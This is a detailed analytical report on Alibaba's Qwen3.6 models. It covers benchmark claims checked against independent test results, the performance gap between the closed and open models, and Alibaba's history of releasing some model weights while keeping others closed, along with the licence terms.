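The SciCode result supports Alibaba's claim of a large improvement over Plus. It doesn't by itself establish first place, which also depends on other models' scores on the same test.

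Alibaba found a gain of 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Artificial Analysis found none on Terminal-Bench Hard. Both results can be right, since a modest improvement may show up on one set of tasks and not on another. Still, a customer who wanted an agent for difficult command-line work had little independent evidence that Max-Preview was worth 2.6 times the price of Plus.

Vals AI, another testing company, ran the flagship through Alibaba's API at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and Alibaba had used 1.0 for its SWE-bench tests of the other Qwen3.6 models. Vals AI's public software-engineering test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. It isn't one of the six benchmarks, so a result on it couldn't confirm or refute Alibaba's claim about SWE-bench Pro.

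First impressions from users were mixed. A Hacker News commenter who had tried several models found Qwen better than Claude at writing single functions but worse at completing a whole programming job on its own. Another user said Qwen spent perhaps 15 seconds on a problem that would have taken OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 15 minutes, and gave a much poorer result. A third preferred Qwen to Claude and Google's Gemini for checking the mathematics in a graphics program. These comments are too few to rank the models, and some may refer to older Qwen versions.

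### Was the SciCode gain 6.3 or 10.8 points?

Alibaba announced that Max-Preview scored 6.3 points higher than Plus on SciCode, but early reports put the gain at 10.8 points. Build Fast with AI used the larger number on 21 April and called it the most important figure in the release. Claw Times, a news site, took the same number from BigGo Finance.

The smaller number is almost certainly right, because it agrees with the difference of 6.2 points that Artificial Analysis measured.

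Alibaba may have first published the SciCode gain as 10.8 and corrected it later. Build Fast with AI copied the other six gains correctly, and BigGo Finance's figures for other benchmarks also match Alibaba's, so it's unlikely that both independently misread only the SciCode figure in the same way. One of them may instead have copied the mistake from the other.

### What the claim establishes

Alibaba's results are good evidence that Max-Preview improved on Plus, especially on SkillsBench and SciCode, and that it could compete with Opus 4.5. They don't show that it was the best coding model of April 2026. Opus 4.7 clearly led on SWE-bench Pro, and Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Max-Preview on the two benchmarks for which both Moonshot and Alibaba had published scores.

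The claim would have been accurate if Alibaba had limited it to the models in its chart. A first place on QwenWebBench or QwenClawBench would have been a reason for someone choosing a model to try Max-Preview on their own work, but not to assume it would beat a newer rival.

Leading scores have since risen considerably. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which was last updated in September 2026 and is now archived.

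## How far behind the closed flagship were the open models?

On Alibaba's own coding tests, Qwen3.6-27B trailed Max-Preview by about 4 to 7 percentage points, and 35B-A3B trailed it by 8 to 27. Artificial Analysis also found a modest gap, with the 27B model 6 points behind on its general index. By August 2026 Alibaba had released another open 27B model that scored higher than Max-Preview.

### Alibaba's results for the four models

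| Benchmark | Max-Preview | Plus | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.3% | 56.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Not stated | 78.8% | 77.2% | 73.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 61.6% | 59.3% | 51.5% |
| SkillsBench | About 55.6% | About 45.7% | 48.2% | 28.7% |
| QwenWebBench (rating) | 1558 | About 1502 | 1487 | 1397 |

The open models' scores come from Alibaba Cloud's results for the 27B model, and Plus's SWE-bench Verified score comes from Dataconomy's *Qwen3.6 Plus* (2026). The closed models' SkillsBench scores are calculated from three figures: Alibaba's score of 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, Max-Preview's 10.3-point lead over Opus as reported by Build Fast with AI, and Max-Preview's 9.9-point lead over Plus as reported by Alibaba. Max-Preview's QwenWebBench rating also comes from Build Fast with AI. That site got some other scores wrong, so the closed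 models' figures in the last two rows are less certain.

One of those errors was Opus 4.5's QwenWebBench rating, which Alibaba gave as 1536, not 1182. Max-Preview therefore led Opus 4.5 by only 22 points and should win about 53% of comparisons between the two, not 90%.

These results come from four announcements, and the one for Max-Preview gives no test settings. If Alibaba had corrected more SWE-bench Pro tasks or changed the models in the QwenWebBench ratings between announcements, the columns wouldn't be fully comparable. That seems unlikely, at least for the open models, because Alibaba Cloud listed three of the same models on 16 April and again on 22 April with identical scores on both tests. Plus's result also has some outside support. Artificial Analysis measured it at 61.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the test on which Alibaba reported 61.6%.

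### The gap depends on the task

Max-Preview solved about 28 more of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks than the 27B model. That is more than twice the difference chance would typically produce, so the flagship was probably better at this kind of work. It led by five or six tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench and about six out of 78 on SkillsBench. Neither lead is conclusive alone, but all the results favour the flagship.

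Plus had a smaller lead over the 27B model. It solved about 23 more tasks on SWE-bench Pro, but only eight more of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified and two more on Terminal-Bench. It probably did slightly worse on SkillsBench. Developers could therefore download a model nearly as good at coding as the one Alibaba recommended for coding agents.

The two open models are close on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.2% and 73.4%, and almost level on QwenClawBench, at 53.4 and 52.6. On SkillsBench they are far apart, at 48.2% and 28.7%. Small differences in reliability can add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets 98% of its steps right, another gets 96% right, and any mistake ruins the task. The models would complete 90% and 82% of five-step tasks, but 45% and 20% of 40-step tasks. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker.

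Alibaba's results on Claw-Eval, another test of agents, fit this explanation. The 27B model averaged 72.4, compared with 68.7 for 35B-A3B. The gap was wider on a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. On that measure, the 27B model scored 60.6 and 35B-A3B scored 50.0. The stricter measure is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent working unattended.

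Training probably matters too. The previous generation's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same architecture as the Qwen3.6 model that scored 28.7% on SkillsBench, but it scored only 4.4%.

One user's test suggests that the scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. The user reported on Hugging Face that Alibaba's 8-bit version of the 27B model, running in Claude Code, had solved 450 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 90.0%, compared with Alibaba's figure of 77.2%. The user also gave a figure of 88.0%, apparently from before they reran crashed attempts and regraded four tasks.

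This improvement is about three times the gap between the two open models, but it is weak evidence. The user had put about 47,000 lines of custom software between Claude Code and the model, and that much code could do more than translate requests. The gain is also far larger than the few points of difference that changing the scaffold usually makes.

### Did the 27B model beat one 15 times its size?

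In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud said the 27B model outperformed Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, its previous open flagship, "on every major coding benchmark". That model has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Alibaba gave four pairs of scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 76.2% | 5 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5% | 50.9% | 19 of 731 |
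| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3% | 52.5% | 6 of 89 |
| SkillsBench | 48.2% | 30.0% | 14 of 78 |

Only the SkillsBench difference is clearly large. The five-task difference on SWE-bench Verified could easily be due to chance, and the leads on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench suggest a real difference but don't settle it.

The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reported that the 27B model led the 397B model on "nearly every" coding benchmark, but the 27B model scored higher on all ten that Alibaba listed. The article's wording may reflect the comparison with Opus 4.5, which beat the 27B model on several of them. The ten wins together are better evidence of an improvement than most of the individual margins, though Alibaba chose the benchmarks and some of them overlap.

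The claim is therefore accurate for Alibaba's tests, but it is less surprising than the parameter counts suggest. The 27B model has 27 billion active parameters and the 397B model has 17 billion, so the 27B model does about 60% more arithmetic per token. Its advantage is in memory, since its 16-bit weights take up 54 GB, compared with about 794 GB for the 397B model.

The older Qwen3.5-27B was already competitive with the 397B model at repairing codebases. It scored 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly above the larger model's 50.9%, and tied with it at 69.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Qwen3.6-27B improved much more on other work, scoring 59.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 41.6%, and 48.2% on SkillsBench, up from 27.2%.

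### World knowledge

Alibaba Cloud advertised "stronger world knowledge" for Max-Preview. It reported that the model scored 2.3 points higher than Plus on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many academic fields, and 5.3 points higher on QwenChineseBench. Those gains alone don't establish how far the flagship was ahead of the open models.

The 397B model is a useful substitute, because its size is public and Alibaba tested it alongside the smaller models:

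| Knowledge test | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| MMLU-Redux | 94.9% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 70.4% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 93.0% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 90.0% |

Although the 27B model won all ten coding comparisons, it lost all four of these. Its knowledge scores also hardly changed from the previous generation. It gained 0.4 points on SuperGPQA, compared with 17.7 on Terminal-Bench. Better training evidently made a model of this size a much better agent without adding much knowledge.

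A likely reason is that facts take up space in the weights. A model can apply one programming pattern, such as looping through a list, to millions of programs, but it has to store the year an obscure company was founded separately because it can't work that out from a pattern. A model with fewer parameters has less room for such facts and tends to keep the ones that appear most often in its training text. The investor Tunguz similarly suggests in a blog post, *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI*, that small models make up for memorising less by reasoning more.

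35B-A3B scored slightly lower than the 27B model on all four tests, even though it has more parameters. It uses far fewer parameters for each token, which may make it harder for the model to combine the information it has stored.

A coding agent can often make up for missing knowledge by reading a library's source code or documentation. The gap matters more for a chatbot that answers history questions without web search, because it may have nothing to consult.

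### The Artificial Analysis index in April 2026

Artificial Analysis tests models itself and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 gave equal weight to agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the index as an average of ten benchmarks, including tests of economically useful work and of whether a model can recall facts without guessing.

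| Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | Max-Preview | Plus | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 51.8 | 50 | 45.8 |
| Coding index | 44.9 | 42.9 | 36.5 |
| Agentic index | 69.9 | 70.8 | 64.5 |
| SciCode | 46.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 43.9% | 43.9% | 34.8% |

Design for Online lists these results for each model. 35B-A3B reportedly scored 43 or 44 on the Intelligence Index. The 27B model was close to Plus on SciCode but nine points behind both closed models on Terminal-Bench Hard. Alibaba found a smaller gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which suggests that the closed models' advantage was larger on harder command-line work.

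Coding accounts for only about two of the six points between Max-Preview and the 27B model on the overall index. Design for Online doesn't fully break down the rest for Max-Preview, but its results for Plus and the 27B model give some idea of where it comes from. Plus led the 27B model by 7.6 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following, by 4.1 on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and by 1.0 on reasoning over long documents.

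Turning off reasoning made a bigger difference than choosing the smaller model. The 27B model's index score fell from 45.8 to 37.1, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* (2026). Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* gives 31.5 for the other open model. Part of that low score comes from a 1.3% result on SciCode, which is so poor that the model may have been answering in the wrong format.

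Alibaba's flagship wasn't ahead of all open models. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. But each has at least a trillion parameters, so none can replace the 27B model on a laptop.

Artificial Analysis introduced new per-task measures only with a later version of its index, so they can't be used to compare the costs of these April results directly. On Vals AI's own index, Max-Preview scored 59.66% and averaged $0.54 and 13 minutes per test. The 27B model cost $0.29 per task on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index. Because the tasks were different, these figures don't show that the 27B model was cheaper for the same work.

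### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

Artificial Analysis has since revised its index several times. Version 4.1, announced in June, replaced three benchmarks with harder versions, removed a fourth and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 added harder terminal tasks. Version 5 followed in October and, according to its methodology, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

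| Index version | Max-Preview | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (April 2026) | 51.8 | 45.8 | 43 or 44 | Not yet released |
| 4.1.1 (August) | – | 38 | – | 52 |
| 4.3 (autumn) | 28, estimated | – | 18.2 | 34 |
| 5.0.2 (November) | – | – | – | 20 |

Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 52 to 20 because the tests became harder; its weights did not change. Its first score and Max-Preview's 51.8 from April come from different tests, so they don't show that the two models were level.

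### How long the flagship's lead lasted

Alibaba released the open Qwen3.8-27B less than four months after Max-Preview. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives it 34 points on version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3.6 Max Preview* gives Max-Preview an estimated 28. That Spanish-language page doesn't name the index version, but its list of tests matches version 4.3. The hosting company Doubleword lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 18.2.

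The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because Max-Preview's score is an estimate, but a comparison with its successor also favours the open model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1 and the closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 47, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Unless Qwen3.7-Max was worse than the preview it replaced, Max-Preview would have scored no higher than 47.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, wrote that the new model scored only one point below GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). He called it "truly astonishing".

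Qwen3.8-27B needed a lot of reasoning to reach those scores. It wrote 198 million tokens during the version 4.3.2 tests and cost $0.82 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37 at its highest setting and cost $0.18 per task. At its medium reasoning setting, Qwen3.8-27B scored 28, the same as the estimate for Max-Preview. The cost per task was higher with less reasoning, at $0.90 on the medium setting and $1.91 with reasoning turned off, perhaps because the model needed more attempts or steps.

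Even at its low setting, Qwen3.8-27B scores higher than Qwen3.6-27B on these tests, at about the same cost per task. Qwen3.6-27B scored 38 on version 4.1.1 at $0.29 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the newer model 43 points at its low setting, for $0.26 per task.

The open Qwen3.8-27B had caught up with Alibaba's April flagship, but it still trailed the company's newest one, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 58 on version 4.1.1, six points higher.

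By November, when version 5.0.2 was in use, Qwen3.8-27B's score was 20 and its cost had risen to $3.53 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Artificial Analysis showed no score on that version for Max-Preview or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Recognising altered photographs

The newer model isn't better at everything. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on famous images, including historical photographs, film stills and paintings. They made 1,507 edited versions, most of which contradicted one known fact. One edit put George Orwell, who died in 1950, into a photograph of the 1986 World Cup final. A model got credit only if it identified the change or explained the contradiction, not if it just called the image fake.

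When asked only whether each image was authentic, Qwen3.6-27B earned credit on 19.8% of the edited images, the same as GPT-5.6. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash led with 46.6%. Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.3%, less than the older Qwen3.5-27B's 17.9%.

Qwen3.6-27B scored 51.7% at detecting objects that didn't belong, but only 5.3% at detecting people who couldn't have been there. When the researchers prompted it to check the image against its stored knowledge, its overall score rose to 26.1%, but its accuracy on genuine photographs fell from 78.9% to 65.6% because it rejected more of them.

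Qwen3.6-27B was also easy to mislead. When the researchers suggested that a genuine image looked AI-generated, it called the image authentic only 63.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% for GPT-5.6. People using the model to check photographs would therefore do better to avoid leading questions. Max-Preview is text-only, so it couldn't check images.

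## Did Alibaba divide its models this way before and after Qwen3.6?

Before April 2026, Alibaba had kept its Max models closed for more than two years while releasing the weights of smaller ones. With Qwen3.6, the largest open model was much smaller than before. In August Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time, but in November it launched the next Max model without releasing its weights.

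### Closed Max models since January 2024

Max-Preview was not Alibaba's first closed flagship, though some accounts described it that way. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, wrote that Alibaba had shipped its top model as a closed product "for the first time", and van Weelie called this a first in the history of the Qwen series.

Alibaba Cloud's API documentation lists fixed versions of Qwen-Max from 7 January, 3 April and 28 April 2024. Qwen introduced the 28 April version as "a larger model" than its open ones, the largest of which was then the 110-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-110B. Alibaba had just opened that model, according to Futu's *Tongyi Qianwen launches the largest open source model with 110 billion parameters*. Developers could use the 28 April version of Qwen-Max through an API, and the public could try it on a demo page.

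In 2024 the closed model was only slightly better than the open one. Qwen reported that the closed model scored 8.96 on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of 10, and the open one 8.88. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, the closed model was rated 1186 and the open one 1172. Under the Elo formula, the closed model should win about 52% of comparisons between the two.

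Alibaba repeated the arrangement with the next generations. It released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, and the largest open one had 72 billion parameters. It added the hosted Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-max*, a later documentation page, lists Model Studio as the only provider of that model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the start of the whole Max line to January 2025, which is a year too late.

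### The promise to open Qwen2.5-Max

In early 2025, Alibaba planned to release the weights of two Max models. It previewed QwQ-Max, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Max, and Qwen promised to release both "soon" under the Apache 2.0 license.

Qwen had the new model write the announcement and left the model's reasoning in the published text. According to that reasoning, Qwen's staff had included the open release among the points they wanted the announcement to cover, which suggests that the model did not make up the plan. The Standard's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* also reported the plan as the development team's own.

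Alibaba evidently never opened Qwen2.5-Max, since Qwen wrote in August 2026 that Qwen3.8 was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time".

### When Alibaba's best model was open

In mid-2025, Alibaba's top model was the open Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 rather than a Max model, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet*. Alibaba then surpassed it with the closed Qwen3-Max, which had more than four times as many parameters. In its September 2025 announcement, *Qwen3-Max*, Alibaba Cloud called the model its "largest and most capable" so far and offered it through the API and its chat site.

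Five months later, developers could again download a model that was probably close to the best Alibaba sold, at least for coding. Alibaba released the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 16 February 2026 and reported a score of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It had reported 69.6% for its closed flagship, Qwen3-Max, at launch, or 33 fewer of the 500 tasks. The comparison puts Qwen3-Max at a disadvantage, because Alibaba had tested a version that didn't reason before answering and was still training one that did.

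### What changed in April 2026

The clearest change was to Plus. In February, Plus was the hosted form of the open 397B model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, quotes the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin as saying that the hosted version added a million-token context window, web search and a tool for running code. Customers could also download the same 807 GB model and run it elsewhere. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus in April without a matching download.

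Qwen3.6-Plus may be the same 397B design with more training. It shares the "Plus" name and context window of the February version, and Alibaba reused the older architecture for the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is an inference, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed the size of Qwen3.6-Plus.

Alibaba also opened far fewer Qwen3.6 models than Qwen3.5 models. Qwen's project page lists eight open Qwen3.5 models, released over two weeks, with between 0.8 billion and 397 billion parameters. It lists only two for Qwen3.6, and the larger has 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest Qwen3.5 model. Alibaba also didn't replace the second-largest open Qwen3.5 model, which had 122 billion parameters.

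This mattered most to organisations with a powerful server of their own. Eight 80 GB graphics cards have 640 GB of memory in total, enough for the 397B model at 8 bits per weight. These organisations had no Qwen3.6 model of similar size to switch to. They could keep using the 397B model from February or switch to the 27B model, which was better at coding but had less factual knowledge.

The reports of a "first" closed flagship probably came from comparing Qwen3.6 with Qwen3.5 alone. The main Qwen3.5 release was open and the main Qwen3.6 releases were closed, so anyone who started following Qwen in February would have seen a sudden change of policy.

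Alibaba released no open models in May. Alibaba Cloud presented Qwen3.7-Max at its summit in Hangzhou, and the company released a preview of Qwen3.7-Plus at the same time, but both were closed. Qwen's list of open releases goes directly from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, with a 16-week gap between 22 April and 12 August. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described a "shift from open to closed models", which was fair for that spring but less accurate for the Max line, whose earlier models had also been closed.

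### Alibaba opens Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights the following week, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. This time it kept its promise, releasing the weights on 12 August and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August, according to Qwen.

The downloadable flagship, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. It was Alibaba's newest and strongest model. In Alibaba's tests, the hosted version scored 67.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 60.6% for Qwen3.7-Max, which was less than three months old. Customers could previously use Max models only through an API (Lv, 2026, *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*).

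The download doesn't do everything the hosted version does:

| | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text, images, video | Text |
| Reasoning before the answer | Optional | Always on |
| Context window (tokens) | 1,000,000 by default | 262,144, extendable to 1,010,000 |
| Built-in tools | Yes | No |

The loss of image input matters because, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained the model to check its own work by looking at it. After building a web page, for example, the hosted model can examine a picture of the result and detect that two buttons overlap. The downloadable model can read the page's code but can't see the page, so its users would need a second model for that check.

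The context window is less of an obstacle. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the open version doesn't support the full million tokens, but Qwen's model card gives an extended limit slightly above a million.

It isn't clear whether the two versions are otherwise identical. Qwen describes the hosted one as "the official version based on" the downloadable weights. The model card labels its benchmark scores "Qwen3.8-Max", the hosted model's name, so people who download the weights can't be sure of getting exactly the same results. Alibaba had said plainly that the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and its hosted form, Flash, were the same model.

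Few people can run a model this large. At 16 bits, its weights take up about 4.8 TB, enough to fill 60 graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits they still need 1.2 TB, nearly twice what the eight-card server in the earlier example can hold. Two weeks later, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model better suited to that server. Willison gives its size as 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active.

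For most developers, the practical benefit of the open flagship is that other companies can host it, which they couldn't do with Max-Preview. The number that do will depend partly on its licence.

### What the Qwen3.8-Max licence requires

Alibaba released the flagship's weights under a licence of its own. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares it to the MIT licence, a short and very permissive one, with extra conditions for large commercial users:

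- A company that offers the model as a service, or builds certain AI assistants on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once its revenue passes $50 million a year.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to credit the model.

eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that the $50 million can fall in any 12 consecutive months, and that the rule doesn't cover internal use. Alibaba also exempts some tools that do a single job or have nothing to do with office work. A bank with billions in revenue could therefore run the model on its own servers for its staff without asking Alibaba, and a start-up earning $5 million from a coding assistant could use it freely. A hosting company with $60 million in revenue would have to negotiate.

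Alibaba defined hosting broadly. Its term "model as a service" covers any arrangement in which outsiders run or fine-tune the model while the provider keeps control over its inputs or parameters, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). Forkast found no restriction by country.

The published accounts differ on which revenue determines whether a company needs a separate licence for Qwen3.8-Max. eWeek refers to the total revenue of the business, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* refers to the revenue of services built on the model. Suppose a cloud company earns $10 billion a year, of which $1 million comes from hosting Qwen3.8-Max. It would need a separate licence under eWeek's reading but not under the other. A company in that position should have a lawyer read the licence.

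The cost of a separate licence is also uncertain. Five days before the weights came out, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of what large commercial users earned from the model, but hadn't settled on a percentage. Neither eWeek nor Forkast mentions a fixed share in the final terms, so Alibaba probably negotiates the price with each company.

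Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, which has none of these conditions, so the hosting company with $60 million in revenue may sell access to it without permission. The 27B download also accepts images and video, and users can turn its reasoning off. Alibaba therefore put fewer limits on the smaller model's features and use than on the larger model's.

Forkast presents the flagship's licence as a departure from an "Apache 2.0 era", which was fairly short. *More, Better Open Source Options* reports that in 2024 companies needed special arrangements to use the 72B version of Qwen2.5 commercially, although Alibaba released many of the smaller versions under Apache 2.0. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* required a company to request a licence if its product had more than 100 million monthly users.

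The $50 million revenue limit affects many more companies than the older condition, which affected only a handful of the world's largest internet companies. Alibaba aimed the limit at businesses that might compete with its own cloud service. Qwen also used to state on its project page that all its open-weight models used Apache 2.0, but it now tells users to check the licence file that comes with each model.

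### Qwen4-Max is closed again

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview that began on 11 November. It is available only through Alibaba's API and apps. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that Alibaba's announcement contains no plan to release the model's weights. Alibaba promised open weights only for the smaller Qwen4 models. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that it would release the small and medium sizes one after another.

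The new flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion for each token instead of 95 billion. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. A company that hosts a Qwen model now has a practical reason to prefer the closed version, since the open Qwen3.8-Max does about a third more arithmetic for every token.

Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, but it published the model's parameter count, as it had for Qwen3-Max. It had not done so for Max-Preview or Qwen3.7-Max. Developers could also study part of the new design before the launch through the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had described as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture.

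The summary of Stan's article on the launch contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", which suggests that Alibaba normally released their weights. Alibaba did release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max, Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max were all closed. PyTorchKR more carefully compares the new model only with Qwen3.8-Max.

### The release record

The table compares each closed Max model with the largest open general-purpose model of its time. It leaves out Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, a larger model for programming that Alibaba opened in July 2025. For releases from April 2026 on, it includes only open models of the same generation.

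| Date | Closed Max model | Largest open general-purpose model | Licence of the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428, size not stated exactly | Qwen1.5-110B | Alibaba's own |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max, size not stated exactly | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba's own |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, over 1 trillion parameters | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3-Max, from the year before | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Apache 2.0 |
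| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, size undisclosed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max, size undisclosed | None | – |
| August 2026 | None, though the hosted Qwen3.8-Max has extra features | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Alibaba's own, with revenue limits |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | None at launch; smaller models promised | – |

Alibaba opened larger models both before and after its two closed releases of April and May 2026, which does not fit a steady move towards closed models. Its largest open general-purpose model grew from 72 billion parameters in November 2023, with Qwen-72B, to 397 billion in February 2026. After the two closed releases, the company opened a model six times larger still.

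Alibaba has long sold its Max model as a service and given away smaller ones. This describes most of the record, including Qwen3.6 and Alibaba's plans for Qwen4. But what Alibaba gives away under this practice has varied. Its largest open model was close in size and quality to the closed one in early 2024, but was a small fraction of the size of the 397B model in April 2026.

Alibaba therefore seems to treat the two-part practice as a default and adjust it with each release, choosing how large the open models will be, whether a hosted model such as Plus has a downloadable counterpart, and occasionally whether to open the flagship as well. This is an inference from a few releases in one year, which can't rule out a longer-term plan. If Alibaba opened the next Max model too, the August release would look less like an exception.

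The small models are the safer choice for someone deciding whether to build on Qwen. Alibaba released the weights of a new 27B model in each of February, April and August 2026, the last two under Apache 2.0, so it is reasonable to expect another of about that size. There is much less reason to expect a new open model with 100 to 400 billion parameters. Alibaba also launched four Max models in 2026 and released the weights of only one.

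## Why would Alibaba release some models and withhold others?

When Alibaba announced Max-Preview, it gave no reason for keeping the weights closed. The best-supported explanation is that Alibaba wants to charge for its strongest models and gives away smaller ones to attract developers. That doesn't explain why it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. Competition from other Chinese companies probably played a part in that decision.

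### What Alibaba has said

Alibaba has said more about why it releases models than about why it withholds them. It said it released the 27B model because users had requested that size most, and it promised open models in "developer-friendly sizes". It called Max-Preview its "next proprietary model" without saying why it would be proprietary.

Alibaba withheld the weights of Plus, which was not a preview, so preview status can't be its only reason for withholding weights. A reader in the Hacker News thread on Alibaba Cloud's announcement had wondered whether the announced model's weights were missing only because it was a preview. That would be a sensible reason to withhold them, since a developer can't recall an unfinished model once people have downloaded it.

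Alibaba has told investors more about its commercial aims. In its results for the quarter before Qwen3.6, it wrote that its AI investments had moved "from incubation to commercialization at scale". Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), dated 20 May, describes a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, whose mission is "creating, delivering, and applying tokens". The report also presents hosted models as a large market that the company means to capture.

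So Alibaba wanted to sell more access to its models, but it did not say in these passages that it was closing the flagship for that purpose. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists the opening of Qwen3.8-Max among several recent advances but gives no reason for this opposite decision. The explanations that follow are therefore outsiders' arguments or inferences from what Alibaba did.

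### Revenue from a closed flagship

If a model's weights are open, other cloud companies can sell access to it without having paid to train it. Suppose it costs any host $1 to process a million tokens, and Alibaba needs another $1 to recover its training costs. A rival could charge $1.20 and still make a profit. If the weights are closed, customers who want that model have to pay Alibaba's price.

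In April 2026 Alibaba also ended free access to Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* connects this with the closed flagships, and suggests that Alibaba now wanted its best models to earn money rather than reach as many people as possible. Free coding agents are expensive to provide. At Alibaba's list prices, a developer would use $11.50 worth of tokens a day by having Plus fix ten bugs, each taking the 40 steps described earlier.

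AI Central, a newsletter, points to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. The company has also pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years and raised some cloud storage prices by up to 34% in March. It planned to offer Plus through Wukong, an agent platform for businesses that connects to Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk.

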